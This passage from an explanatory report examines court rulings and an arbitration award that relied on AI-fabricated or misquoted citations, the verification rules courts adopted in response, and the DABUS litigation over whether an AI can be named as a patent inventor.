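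Shahid pointed out on appeal that the order relied on two cases that do not exist. Judge Watkins (2025) wrote in *Shahid v. Esaam* that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have written the order, since she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. Lynch's appeal brief did not respond to the accusation. Seven of its 15 citations were to cases that do not exist, and four were to real but irrelevant cases. She cited one of the invented cases to support her request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees.

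Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the trial-court hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the two fake cases were enough to overcome that presumption, and ordered a new hearing. Lynch had to pay Shahid $2,500, the most the court's rules allow. Watkins made no finding on who had put the cases in the order, because the Court of Appeals cannot take new evidence.

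### Errors from judges' own chambers

The false cases in both Georgia orders had first appeared in a lawyer's brief. In two federal cases in the summer of 2025, the errors came from the judges' own staff.

On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a suit by investors who accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. Three weeks later, a lawyer for the defendants wrote to him listing errors in the opinion, and Neals withdrew it the next day. In August he issued a corrected opinion that reached the same result, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, repeated the lawyer's list in a letter to Neals. The cases cited in the original opinion were real, but the opinion misstated them. According to Grassley (2025), it attributed quotations to the defendants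 that they had not made, quoted passages that do not appear in the decisions cited, and stated the outcomes of some cases backwards.

On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law that bans diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people and groups that were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. It also relied on sworn statements by four people who appear nowhere in the record, according to Grassley's letter to Wingate (2025). The order cited a case that does not exist, according to Mississippi Today's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025). The state's lawyers objected, and Wingate replaced the order within three days. He then called the errors "clerical" and refused to put the original back on the public docket.

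Neither judge publicly explained how the errors had happened until Grassley wrote to them in October. Neals (2025) blamed a law-school intern who had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both wrote that an early draft had gone onto the docket by mistake, before the usual review. Each said he had taken "appropriate action" regarding the staff member but did not say what it was.

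After the intern broke his spoken rule against using AI for drafting and research, Neals put the ban in writing. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Wingate's change seems more likely to work, because it can catch a false citation even if someone on his staff disobeys him. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Neals's ban dismayed some judges and law professors, who argued that courts would gain more by learning to use the technology. Avoiding AI entirely would be hard, since both judges use citation-checking software that has it built in.

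The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, after both rulings. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it to Grassley as a set of suggestions. The guidance advises judges not to hand decisions to AI and to verify its output, and tells them that they remain accountable for the result. It also advises courts to consider whether to disclose their use of AI, but does not require disclosure.

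### An arbitration award in Quebec and an insolvency order in Mumbai

Parties to an arbitration choose a private decision-maker in place of a judge, and usually cannot appeal the decision. The Osman centre, which houses adults for Quebec's public health service, claimed about C$1.2 million, saying it had kept places open without pay for 23 months. Its contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the centre gave notice nearly three years after the health service's final refusal to pay. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim on 8 August 2025.

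Jeanniot relied on an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award to show that such a deadline was lawful, but none of the five exists. The centre and its trade association asked a court to annul his award. They showed that the reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases, and the Quebec legal publisher SOQUIJ confirmed that the earlier award did not exist.

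In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Martin Sheehan could not annul the arbitration award merely for getting the law wrong. He thought the result was defensible anyway, since Quebec's appeal court had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract. But a court can annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure, and the parties had agreed that a person they chose would decide. Sheehan drew on the observation in earlier rulings that judges often discover their first impression was wrong when they try to write down their reasons. Someone who delegates the writing loses that check. Every source the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had used to support his own reasoning was invented, so Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had probably handed the decision to AI and not reviewed the result.

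The health authority objected that no expert had testified to AI use. Sheehan answered that a civil court needs proof only on a balance of probabilities. He also wrote that a wrong reference should not always invalidate an award, and that courts should weigh how serious the fault was and whether it affected the outcome. He gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator and imposed no penalty on Jeanniot.

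India's Supreme Court was much stricter in July 2026. In August 2024, the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai had opened insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's bank loans. One of its directors, Pooja Ramesh Singh, appealed, arguing that a corporate reorganisation had moved the debt elsewhere. The appeal tribunal rejected this argument in September 2025 and repeated the names of six precedents from the first order.

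In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), Singh's lawyer told the Supreme Court of India that six precedents cited in a tribunal's decision were fake and probably came from AI. The judges looked up all six and found that three citations led to no case, two were to real cases that do not contain the quoted paragraphs, and the sixth had the wrong case name and an invented paragraph. The bank swore that its lawyers had never cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The judges treated the material as AI-generated, though the judgment contains no account from the tribunal's members of how they worked.

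The judges set aside both rulings without deciding whether Essel owed the money. They held that a decision tainted by even an "iota" of fake precedent must be set aside, whether or not it affected the outcome. This spares a court from guessing what the tribunal would have decided without the fake cases, but it can harm a party that did nothing wrong. The bank lost a ruling it had held for 22 months because of citations that, by its account, it had nothing to do with. It may win again, because the appeal tribunal had also relied on a clause in the guarantee under which a merger does not end it. Sheehan's approach would at least have let the bank argue that the fake cases made no difference.

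### Why the checks failed

| Ruling | What it decided | Who noticed | How long it stood | Consequences for those responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Payne*, Georgia | Denied a new trial for murder | Supreme Court justices | Nearly 8 months | Prosecutor barred from that court for six months; extra training |
| *Shahid*, Georgia | Refused to reopen a divorce | The wife, on appeal | At least 11 months | Husband's lawyer penalised $2,500 |
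| Neals, New Jersey | Let an investors' suit continue | The defendants' lawyer | 23 days | Unspecified action over the intern |
| Wingate, Mississippi | Blocked a state law | The state's lawyers | 3 days | Unspecified action over the law clerk |
| Jeanniot, Quebec | Dismissed a C$1.2 million claim | The losing side | Over 8 months | No penalty in the judgment |
| Tribunal, Mumbai | Opened insolvency proceedings | A director's lawyer, on second appeal | 22 months | No penalty in the judgment |

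The figure for *Shahid* is a minimum, counted from July 2024, when the Court of Appeals of Georgia agreed to hear the case (*Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, 2024).

Opposing parties were fairly good at catching the errors in Neals's and Wingate's rulings, but only after the rulings were public, because parties do not see what a judge's staff have written until it is issued. In Georgia the other side could have caught the false cases earlier, because they were in the lawyers' briefs before they reached the orders. Neither opinion explains why nobody did. Many of the bad citations in *Payne* were to real cases, which makes them harder to spot.

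Proposed orders probably make this problem worse. A judge may sign one assuming that the lawyer who wrote it has read the cases, and anyone who reads the signed order will assume that the judge has read them. India's Supreme Court acknowledged that courts "implicitly trust lawyers" about precedents and would struggle if they had to verify every one.

An appeal can miss non-existent cases because appeal courts concentrate on the arguments that the parties raise. Singh's first appeal was about the reorganisation and a 2017 loan letter, so the appeal tribunal could repeat the list of precedents without looking any of them up. Aggarwal, Desikan and Patel, in *Non-existent citations, real consequences*, note that neither side's lawyers had caught the problem by then. They suggest requiring a standard list of citations in every filing, so that simple software could check that the cases exist. If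 the bank is right about where the citations came from, the tribunal would have had to run the same check on its own draft to catch them.

In each of these cases, the opposing party was taking part when the false citations entered the ruling. Shahid missed the 2022 divorce, but was contesting the case by the time Lynch cited the false cases. False citations are probably more likely to get into a ruling when one side does not appear, and less likely to be found, because nobody is there to look them up. Both federal errors surfaced in cases with well-funded parties. In a Senate speech, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley feared that a poor litigant or one without a lawyer might never have uncovered them.

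### Do judges get off lightly?

Grassley mainly complained that courts punish lawyers for mistakes they forgive in judges. Courts had fined lawyers and removed them from cases, he said, yet some judges seemed to think that "accountability runs only one way". He thought a judge should not be able to blame an intern for a bad decision, since a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. In his letter to Wingate, he gave an example from the judge's own court. On 1 August 2025 Wingate wrote that "no further explanation is warranted" for his errors. A month later, in another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how non-existent authorities had got into a brief.

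The argument against fining judges is that a bad ruling already has a remedy. A higher court can vacate it or the judge can withdraw it, and the losing side gets a new decision. Fining judges for errors in their rulings would also give every disappointed litigant a way to retaliate against them, which is one reason to leave misconduct to separate bodies such as Georgia's judicial conduct commission.

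Correcting the ruling works best in the case of Neals, who fixed his opinion within weeks and came to the same conclusion. It helps Payne and the bank in Mumbai less, because both have to go through the same stage again because of something they did not do. No correction happens when nobody notices the error, or when a higher court notices it and lets the ruling stand. *Use of AI-Generated Non-Existent Judgments Amounts to Judicial Misconduct* (Nidhi, 2026) describes an Indian case in which a trial judge relied on several non-existent judgments, and the High Court accepted that the judge had acted in good faith and upheld the order.

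Grassley's case for requiring explanations is stronger than his case for penalties. The court sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata* largely for what they did after the warnings, and by that standard Wingate's response in August was poor. Requiring a judge to say in the case file what went wrong would not threaten judicial independence. Both federal judges said they had taken the faulty rulings off the public docket so that nobody would cite them, but a prominent notice of withdrawal could have achieved that while leaving the text available. Copies remain in the case files because lawyers had attached them to their own filings. Grassley wrongly complained that Neals's corrected opinion did not mention the first one. Neals pointed to a footnote that does.

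The Indian judgment of July 2026 also treats lawyers and judges differently, calling it "misconduct" for a lawyer to cite unverified AI precedents and a "serious lapse" for a judge to rely on them. It directs the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to set up a committee and draw up disciplinary rules, but orders nothing similar for judges. The same two justices had taken a harsher view four months earlier, in the case of the trial judge whom the High Court had excused. They said that relying on fake judgments might be misconduct and not just a legal error, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing "AI-Generated Fake Judgments", Terms It Misconduct* (2026).

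## Court rules that make filers vouch for their citations

Courts cannot look up every citation they receive, so many require filers to promise that they have looked up their own. Some also ask whether the filer used AI. Florida tried both approaches in the first half of 2026, then chose one for the whole state.

### Florida's change of course

In January 2026, the Florida trial-court circuits serving Miami-Dade and Broward counties, the state's two largest, each began requiring filers to disclose when they had used generative AI to prepare a document, according to Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*. On 19 May the two circuits replaced those orders with a matching pair, according to WLRN's *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026).

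The Miami-Dade version, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), applied to lawyers and to people representing themselves. Anyone who used generative AI to "draft or generate content" for a filing had to disclose it and certify that they had read and verified every citation. If they did not comply, a judge could strike the filing, fine them, dismiss their case or, if they were a lawyer, report them to the state bar.

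The order exempted AI used only for routine legal research, checking citations or tidying grammar. Because of the research exemption, a lawyer who took an invented case from an AI research tool and then wrote the argument unaided did not have to disclose using AI, although the order separately banned invented citations. Some of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample had used such tools.

The May orders lasted 27 days. On 28 May the Florida Supreme Court amended Rule 2.515, which governs signatures on court documents, effective 15 June. In a companion order, *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz called the circuits' orders reasonable but objected to the "patchwork" they had created. He barred lower courts from requiring their own AI disclosures or certificates, though they may still warn people about AI.

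Under the amended rule, everyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." A judge can act on a breach with or without a motion from the other side, after giving the signer notice and a hearing. The penalties include a reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissing the case, and ordering payment of costs and legal fees.

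The rule does not mention AI, so it makes no difference how a false citation got into a brief. Signers vouch for the grounds of their document only to the best of their knowledge, but their promise about citations has no such qualification. "Accurately cited" plainly covers a wrong case name or page number, and probably a misquotation. It is less clear whether it covers a correctly cited case that does not support the point, which is the error a judge is most likely to miss.

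### The Tenth Circuit and other courts

The Tenth Circuit is the first of the 13 US federal appeals courts to adopt a rule on AI. Lawyers and self-represented litigants who use AI in a filing must certify that a person has verified all the cited authorities and quotations, according to the ABA Journal report *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). The court approved the rule on 20 November 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

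The rule covers more kinds of error than Florida's. According to *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, the filer must confirm that each authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that each decision supports the argument it is cited for. But the rule appears to apply only to documents prepared with AI. A lawyer who denies using AI, as the lawyer in Nebraska's *State v. Smith* did, could argue that she had nothing to certify, an argument she would not have in Florida.

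The Tenth Circuit's judges can fine a filer who breaks the rule, make them pay the opponent's legal fees, strike the document, or end the appeal. They can also treat the affected issue as waived, so the side loses that argument. РАПСИ reports that they can penalise the lawyer, the client or both. Waiver is milder than throwing out a whole appeal, as Alabama's court did in *Ibach*, but it still harms the client for the lawyer's mistake. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* also includes "waiver of the affected issue(s) on appeal". In a criminal case, a defendant could lose the best argument against a conviction.

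Chris Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, told Reuters that the court proposed the rule in September because it kept finding AI-generated material that nobody had checked, even though lawyers already had to check their filings, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The court received only a few comments.

The Fifth Circuit had proposed a similar rule, under which filers would have certified either that they had not used generative AI in drafting or that a person had reviewed all the generated text, according to *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Many lawyers responded that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the court abandoned the proposal in June 2024, seven months after making it, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial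 Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court*. Less than two years later, the court used its existing powers to fine Heather Hersh in *Fletcher*.

Pennsylvania may follow the Tenth Circuit. In October 2026, an advisory committee proposed requiring lawyers and self-represented filers to "thoroughly review" any AI-generated content, including summaries of legal principles, and certify that they have done so. Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) reports that penalties would range from a reprimand to dismissal. Comments closed on 24 November, and the committee can now revise the text or send it to the state's Supreme Court for a vote. Connecticut's state judges already require filers to verify AI output, including AI-generated evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

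### What each design would catch

Courts can ask filers to disclose AI use, certify that they checked the citations, or attach copies of the cases. They can also have the electronic filing system check citations automatically. Two errors from real filings, described earlier, show how much these designs differ. One brief cites *Graham v. Nyquist*, which does not exist, and the other cites *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real case, for a quotation that is not in it.

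| Design | Invented case | Misquoted real case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | Not caught, though a reader may look harder | Not caught, though a reader may look harder |
| Certify the citations | Caught if the signer really looks the case up | Caught if the signer reads the passage itself |
| Attach copies of the cases | Usually caught, because the filer has nothing to attach | Not caught at filing, but a reader can search the attached text |
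| Check automatically at filing | Caught if the system searches an independent database | Missed unless the software compares the quotation with the opinion |

Disclosing the use of AI does not make a filing's citations accurate. In *Perez v. Evans* (2025), a self-represented plaintiff in New York stated 17 times that he was using ChatGPT, but his filing still contained invented citations and quotations. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks court orders on AI, reports that Judge Vernon Broderick declined to penalise him, partly because he had disclosed his use of ChatGPT. A month later Broderick made disclosure compulsory in his cases. His rule also requires a certificate of accuracy, but only for text that AI drafted, not for research. Under this rule, Steven Schwartz, who used ChatGPT to find cases for *Mata* in the same court, could have argued that he had to disclose his use of ChatGPT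 but did not have to certify anything.

A disclosure is also uninformative if everyone makes it. Esquire Solutions reports that many law firms now put an AI certificate on every relevant document because rules differ between courts. One federal judge's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires a statement in each filing whether or not anyone used AI, so leaving it out is itself a breach. Everyone who helped to draft the filing must sign, which would have included Schwartz, who wrote the *Mata* brief but did not sign it.

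Certification works only on filers who will check their citations because they promised to. LoDuca had already made a similar promise under Rule 11 when he signed the *Mata* brief. Asking filers how they checked may work better than asking whether they did, because someone who never opened the cases would have to make up an answer. According to Ropes & Gray, another New York federal judge, John Cronan, found non-existent cases in one filing and told the plaintiffs that any later AI-assisted filing must include a signed description of how they reviewed the citations.

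National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which filers would submit a copy of every case they cite and the filing system would reject any document with a citation that had no matching copy. The article argues that an invented case could never pass because it has no text.

In *Mata*, LoDuca filed copies of the cited cases, but ChatGPT had written most of the copies, so a system that only checked for a matching copy would have accepted them. Requiring copies from an independent database would prevent this, but if the system can fetch the cases itself, the filer doesn't need to attach them.

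Attached copies are more useful against misquotation, because an opponent or a law clerk could search the *Chambers* opinion for the quoted sentence in seconds and find that it is missing. Judge Wingate adopted this check for his own drafts after his faulty order. Attaching copies creates extra work for filers and a much larger record, but the National Law Review article argues that filers have to read the cases anyway and can save each one as they go.

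Automatic checking is the only design that does not depend on the filer's honesty or a reader's attention. It would stop *Graham v. Nyquist* before the other side had to spend money answering it. A simple lookup would pass the *Chambers* brief, because the case exists, and would turn away some honest filers, because free databases do not hold every real decision. Whether a court can reject a filing outright or should only flag it for human review therefore depends on how often the software is wrong.

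### Are these rules necessary?

Critics of AI rules say the existing rules already work. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* cites *Mata* and a Colorado lawyer whom the state suspended in November 2023 for filing unverified ChatGPT citations. The Tenth Circuit, which had no AI rule, had already sanctioned a lawyer and referred her for discipline, Bloomberg Law reports. The Texas Lawbook called the Fifth Circuit's proposal "largely redundant" and warned that it might lead to satellite litigation, such as disputes over whether an opponent had used AI. Judge Fuentes withdrew a disclosure order as no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

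Disclosure can also put honest people at a disadvantage. Esquire Solutions cites the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who found that workers hide their use of AI partly because people think less of work they know a machine produced. A careful lawyer who discloses AI use therefore invites suspicion that a careless one can avoid by saying nothing, at least until someone finds a fake case. Esquire Solutions still favours disclosure, because it should make firms discuss AI openly and supervise its use. *Perez* suggests that disclosure helps a filer who turns out to have made a mistake, but it does little for one who checked everything.

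These objections are much weaker against a rule like Florida's, which makes the same demand of everyone. The objection that the rule is redundant still applies, but an explicit rule can make penalties easier to impose. Castel and Bush both had to find bad faith or something close to it before they could fine the lawyers in *Mata* and *Whiting*. Under Florida's rule as worded, a judge only has to find that a citation is false. That should reduce arguments over what the lawyer knew, but it gives less protection to someone who made an honest mistake.

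The other argument for explicit rules is that they warn self-represented litigants, who account for most of the known cases and may never have heard of Rule 11. In *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, Christopher Benjamin, a Miami-Dade judge, defended his circuit's first order as a restatement of old duties rather than a ban on AI. The May version warned people without lawyers about AI's "propensity to generate fictitious legal authorities". Florida's replacement rule contains no such warning, so someone who trusts ChatGPT could sign a filing in good faith, believing that the cited cases exist.

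An explicit warning helps only if people read it. In November 2025, a month after Broderick's disclosure rule took effect, he found two invented quotations in a self-represented plaintiff's letter and had to remind the plaintiff of the rule.

### Have false citations fallen?

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison for any court with such a rule, so the evidence is indirect. The National Law Review article concludes that disclosure requirements "are not working" because courts and opponents had caught more than 1,500 instances in three years, over 650 of them in the first five months of 2026. The main weakness of this argument is that it does not separate courts with rules from courts without them. The article also describes the instances as US cases, although the total is close to Charlotin's worldwide count at the time.

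According to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025), the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas had an AI rule for self-represented litigants but continued to see more bad filings, and it announced in October 2025 that it would extend the rule to everyone. The rule may still have slowed the growth in bad filings, since more people were using AI over the same period.

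Henderson reports that Charlotin found fewer cases worldwide in 2026, which Charlotin attributes to greater awareness and better models. The counts are consistent with a decline, because the 650 cases by early June average about four a day and Charlotin's database has grown by about three a day since mid-May. The new rules can explain little of the apparent drop, as Florida's took effect only in June and the Tenth Circuit's is not yet in force.

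Florida would be a good place to measure the effect, since every court in the state changed its rule on the same day. A researcher could take random samples of briefs from before and after 15 June 2026, look up every citation, and compare the change with that in a state without such a rule. Counting court decisions about false citations would be misleading, because if the rule makes penalties easier to impose, judges may write more of these decisions even while false citations become less common.

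## DABUS: patent applications that name an AI as the inventor

A patent examiner cannot look up who made an invention the way a law clerk can look up a cited case, so patent offices rely on the application to name the inventor. Starting in 2018, Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, sought patents in 18 jurisdictions for two inventions, openly naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor.

DABUS stands for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". Thaler's earlier patents describe the approach behind it, in which random disturbances make one neural network produce new combinations of what it has learned and a second network picks out the promising ones. DABUS is not a large language model. In a statement filed with his applications, Thaler wrote that DABUS had received only general training in the field, had no particular problem to solve, and had itself recognised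 that its output was new and important.

One invention is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, a pattern of pits and bulges that repeats at different scales. The bulges of one container fit into the pits of another, so the containers lock together. The shape also improves grip and heat transfer. The other invention is an emergency light that flashes about four times a second in an irregular rhythm meant to catch the eye.

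The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, a web page by the group behind the applications, explains why they named DABUS as the inventor. Misstating the inventor can be a crime in the United States and Canada, and the group thought it unfair to human inventors if someone took credit for a machine's work. They wanted Thaler, not DABUS, to own the patents because he owned the machine, much as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. They first filed two applications in Britain, where the patent office can examine an invention before it asks who made it. Both passed this examination, and in July 2019 Thaler named DABUS as the inventor.

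### How South Africa came to grant the patent

South Africa's patent office checks that an application's paperwork is in order, but not whether the invention is new. It accepted Thaler's container application on 24 June 2021, according to IPWatchdog's *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa Under Formalities Examination* (2021), and granted the patent on 28 July.

An applicant who is not the inventor normally has to prove how he got the right to apply. *South African Patent Office's Recent Grant of a Patent for an Invention* (2021), a note by the law firm Adams & Adams, explains how Thaler avoided this requirement. He applied through the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets one international application lead to many national ones. If the international application contains a declaration of inventorship, the treaty's rules bar a national office from demanding evidence of the inventor's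 identity unless it has reasonable doubts. A 2009 directive from South Africa's registrar also waived proof of the right to apply when the same applicant had made the earlier filings.

The exception for reasonable doubt might have applied, since the application stated that an AI had generated the invention autonomously. Thaler also crossed out the part of the form for declaring how he acquired the right from the inventor. According to Adams & Adams' *AI as Inventor Article*, the registrar did not object. Mhangwane and Cochrane (2022) argue in *South Africa was wrong to patent an AI's 'invention'* that the office should have refused the application.

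In March 2026 the Artificial Inventor Project still listed the patent as issued, and its account of the litigation mentioned no challenge in South Africa, where no judge has had to decide whether an AI can be an inventor. The list does not show whether Thaler has paid the renewal fees that keep a patent in force. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that anyone can ask a special patent court to revoke the patent, for instance because Thaler had no right to apply. Competitors probably have little reason to pay for a challenge unless he tries to enforce it.

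### Australia accepts the AI inventor, then reverses

Within days of the South African grant, Justice Jonathan Beach of Australia's Federal Court ruled in Thaler's favour. He found that the Patents Act does not expressly require a human inventor. He reasoned that the "-or" in "inventor" marks a person or thing that does something, and that "computer", "dishwasher" and "lawnmower" can all mean a person or a machine. The Act also lets someone who "derives" an invention from the inventor apply for the patent. Beach read this broadly enough to cover an owner who takes possession of what his machine produces, without the machine having to transfer any rights to him.

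A larger bench of the same court reversed him on 13 April 2022. The judges held that the right to a patent starts with an invention that came from a human mind, so nobody can derive that right when an application has no human inventor. Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

### Why the United States, Britain and the European Patent Office refused

The US refusal depended on the word "individual", which the Patent Act uses to define an inventor. In August 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that the word means a human being. The court based this on the statute's plain text, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2022). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023. In 2026 it also declined to hear Thaler's appeal in a similar copyright case he had lost, according to another law firm,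 Holland & Knight (2026).

In Britain the dispute was partly about how far a patent office may question an applicant's statement of who the inventor is. The UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) shows how close the Court of Appeal came to accepting the applications. All three appeal judges agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor, but Lord Justice Birss would still have let the applications proceed. He reasoned that the law only requires an applicant to name whomever he believes to be the inventor, and Thaler honestly believed it was DABUS.

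The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in December 2023. British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser", and Lord Kitchin held that this must be a natural person. The judges also held that Thaler did not own the inventions by virtue of owning DABUS, because the rule that the owner of a cow owns its calves applies to physical property and does not extend to ideas. Kitchin stressed that the court was not deciding whether the law ought to protect inventions made by machines.

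Kitchin stressed that nobody had investigated whether DABUS really made the inventions. The office and the courts had to take Thaler's account as true. He added that if Thaler had presented himself as the inventor and DABUS as a sophisticated tool, the outcome "might well have been different".

The European Patent Office (EPO), which examines applications for some forty countries, had refused the DABUS applications for a related reason in December 2021. Its Legal Board of Appeal held that an inventor must have legal capacity, because European law initially gives the right to a patent to the inventor. According to the blog Just Patent Law's summary of the decision (2022), naming a machine would not protect anyone's rights or explain anyone's claim to the patent. But the board knew of no rule against a machine's owner or user naming himself as the inventor.

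### Thaler names himself

Two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler named himself as the inventor on a divisional application, which is split off from an earlier filing. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". In the High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), Judge Michael Tappin found the form "obviously defective" because the attachment contradicted it. Thaler said he had changed his mind because the Supreme Court's decision altered his understanding of the law. Tappin replied that the decision had not changed what makes a person an inventor. *The End of DABUS* (Lambert, 2025) reports that Tappin later refused permission to appeal, as did the Court of Appeal.

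Thaler made the same attempt at the EPO and lost in February 2026. In *T 0528/25* (2026), the EPO Boards of Appeal accepted that a person who contributed to an AI-made invention can be its inventor, but required a clear designation. Thaler's first three designations each had a note crediting DABUS. The examiners rejected them and twice invited him to submit another, but he declined. He waited until weeks before the appeal hearing to offer a form with only his own name, and the board ruled that it came too late. He has already filed a further divisional application, according to Just Patent Law (2026).

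### Germany's middle course

Germany's Federal Court of Justice also requires a human inventor, but its standard is easy to meet. In June 2024 it held that a person qualifies if their contribution significantly influenced the overall result, even if an AI system did most of the work. The kind and intensity of the contribution are not decisive. Thaler could therefore name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, though the court called this addition legally irrelevant. It rejected a version in which he named himself but wrote that an AI had created the invention, because that cast doubt on his claim to be the inventor. The application went back to the German patent office for examination.

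A Swiss court reached a similar result in June 2025. It found that Thaler had supplied data, trained DABUS, accepted its finished solutions and recognised them as an invention. That finding is hard to reconcile with what Thaler told the British office and the EPO, that the machine, not a person, had recognised the invention's novelty. The Swiss patent office did not appeal.

| Office or court | Date | Outcome | Ground |
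|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, patent office | July 2021 | Granted, with DABUS as inventor | Paperwork in order; no examination of substance |
| Australia, single judge | July 2021 | AI inventor accepted | Nothing in the Act expressly requires a human |
| EPO, Legal Board of Appeal | December 2021 | Refused | Inventor must have legal capacity |
| Australia, full court | April 2022 | Earlier ruling reversed | Inventor must be human |
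| United States, Federal Circuit | August 2022 | Refused | "Individual" means a human being |
| New Zealand, High Court | March 2023 | Refused; further appeal pending | A machine cannot be an inventor |
| United Kingdom, Supreme Court | December 2023 | Refused | Inventor must be a person; owning the machine gives no right |
| South Korea, Seoul High Court | May 2024 | Refused; further appeal pending | A machine cannot be an inventor |
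| Germany, Federal Court of Justice | June 2024 | Accepted with Thaler as inventor | A significant human influence is enough |
| Japan, Intellectual Property High Court | January 2025 | Refused | Inventor must be human |
| Switzerland, Federal Administrative Court | June 2025 | Accepted with Thaler as inventor | He trained DABUS and recognised the result |
| United Kingdom, High Court | September 2025 | Refused with Thaler as inventor | His own statement credited DABUS |
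| EPO, Technical Board of Appeal | February 2026 | Refused with Thaler as inventor | Unclear who the inventor was |

By March 2026, Israel, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia had also issued final refusals, though Saudi Arabia had first accepted the paperwork. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's list that month, Thaler was appealing against refusals in Canada, Brazil and China. India and Singapore had not yet decided. South Africa is still the only country to have issued a patent that names DABUS.

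### Inventions filed under a human name

Patent offices knew about DABUS only because Thaler told them. During the Supreme Court hearing, Lord Kitchin asked what would have happened if Thaler had named himself. The British office's lawyer answered that the office would have done nothing, because it does not ask "well, was it really him?" or even check that the person exists. Kitchin explained in his judgment that the office lacks the resources to investigate every applicant's claim.

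Other offices work similarly. Under its rules, the EPO does not verify that the named inventor is the right one. Germany relies on applicants to name the inventor truthfully, and US examiners presume that the name is correct. Applicants filed 3.7 million patent applications worldwide in 2024, according to UN figures quoted in PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026). A patent application describes the invention, not how someone conceived it. Nobody knows how many patents name a person as the inventor of something an AI invented.

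The US test of inventorship is conception, which the courts define as the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Someone who only wants a result, or only builds what someone else has fully worked out, isn't an inventor.

The USPTO has changed how it applies this to AI. Its February 2024 guidance used the *Pannu* factors, a test named after a 1998 case that courts use for human co-inventors. A person had to contribute significantly to the conception, make a contribution that was not trivial compared with the whole invention, and do more than explain what was already known. In effect, examiners were to ask whether the person would have counted as a co-inventor if the AI had been a human colleague.

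In November 2025 the US patent office replaced its guidance on inventions made with AI. The new guidance classes AI with laboratory equipment, and the only test is whether a person conceived the invention. The office no longer uses the *Pannu* factors to judge a person's contribution against the AI's, but they still apply when deciding which of several people are joint inventors.

On paper, the new approach may be stricter for someone working alone, though it sounds friendlier to applicants. The 2024 test let a person supply one significant part of the idea and leave the rest to the AI, whereas the 2025 test requires them to have had the complete idea in mind. Much then depends on whether understanding the AI's part counts as conceiving it, which no court has decided. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a client alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, notes that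 the guidance does not bind judges.

### How the question comes back after the grant

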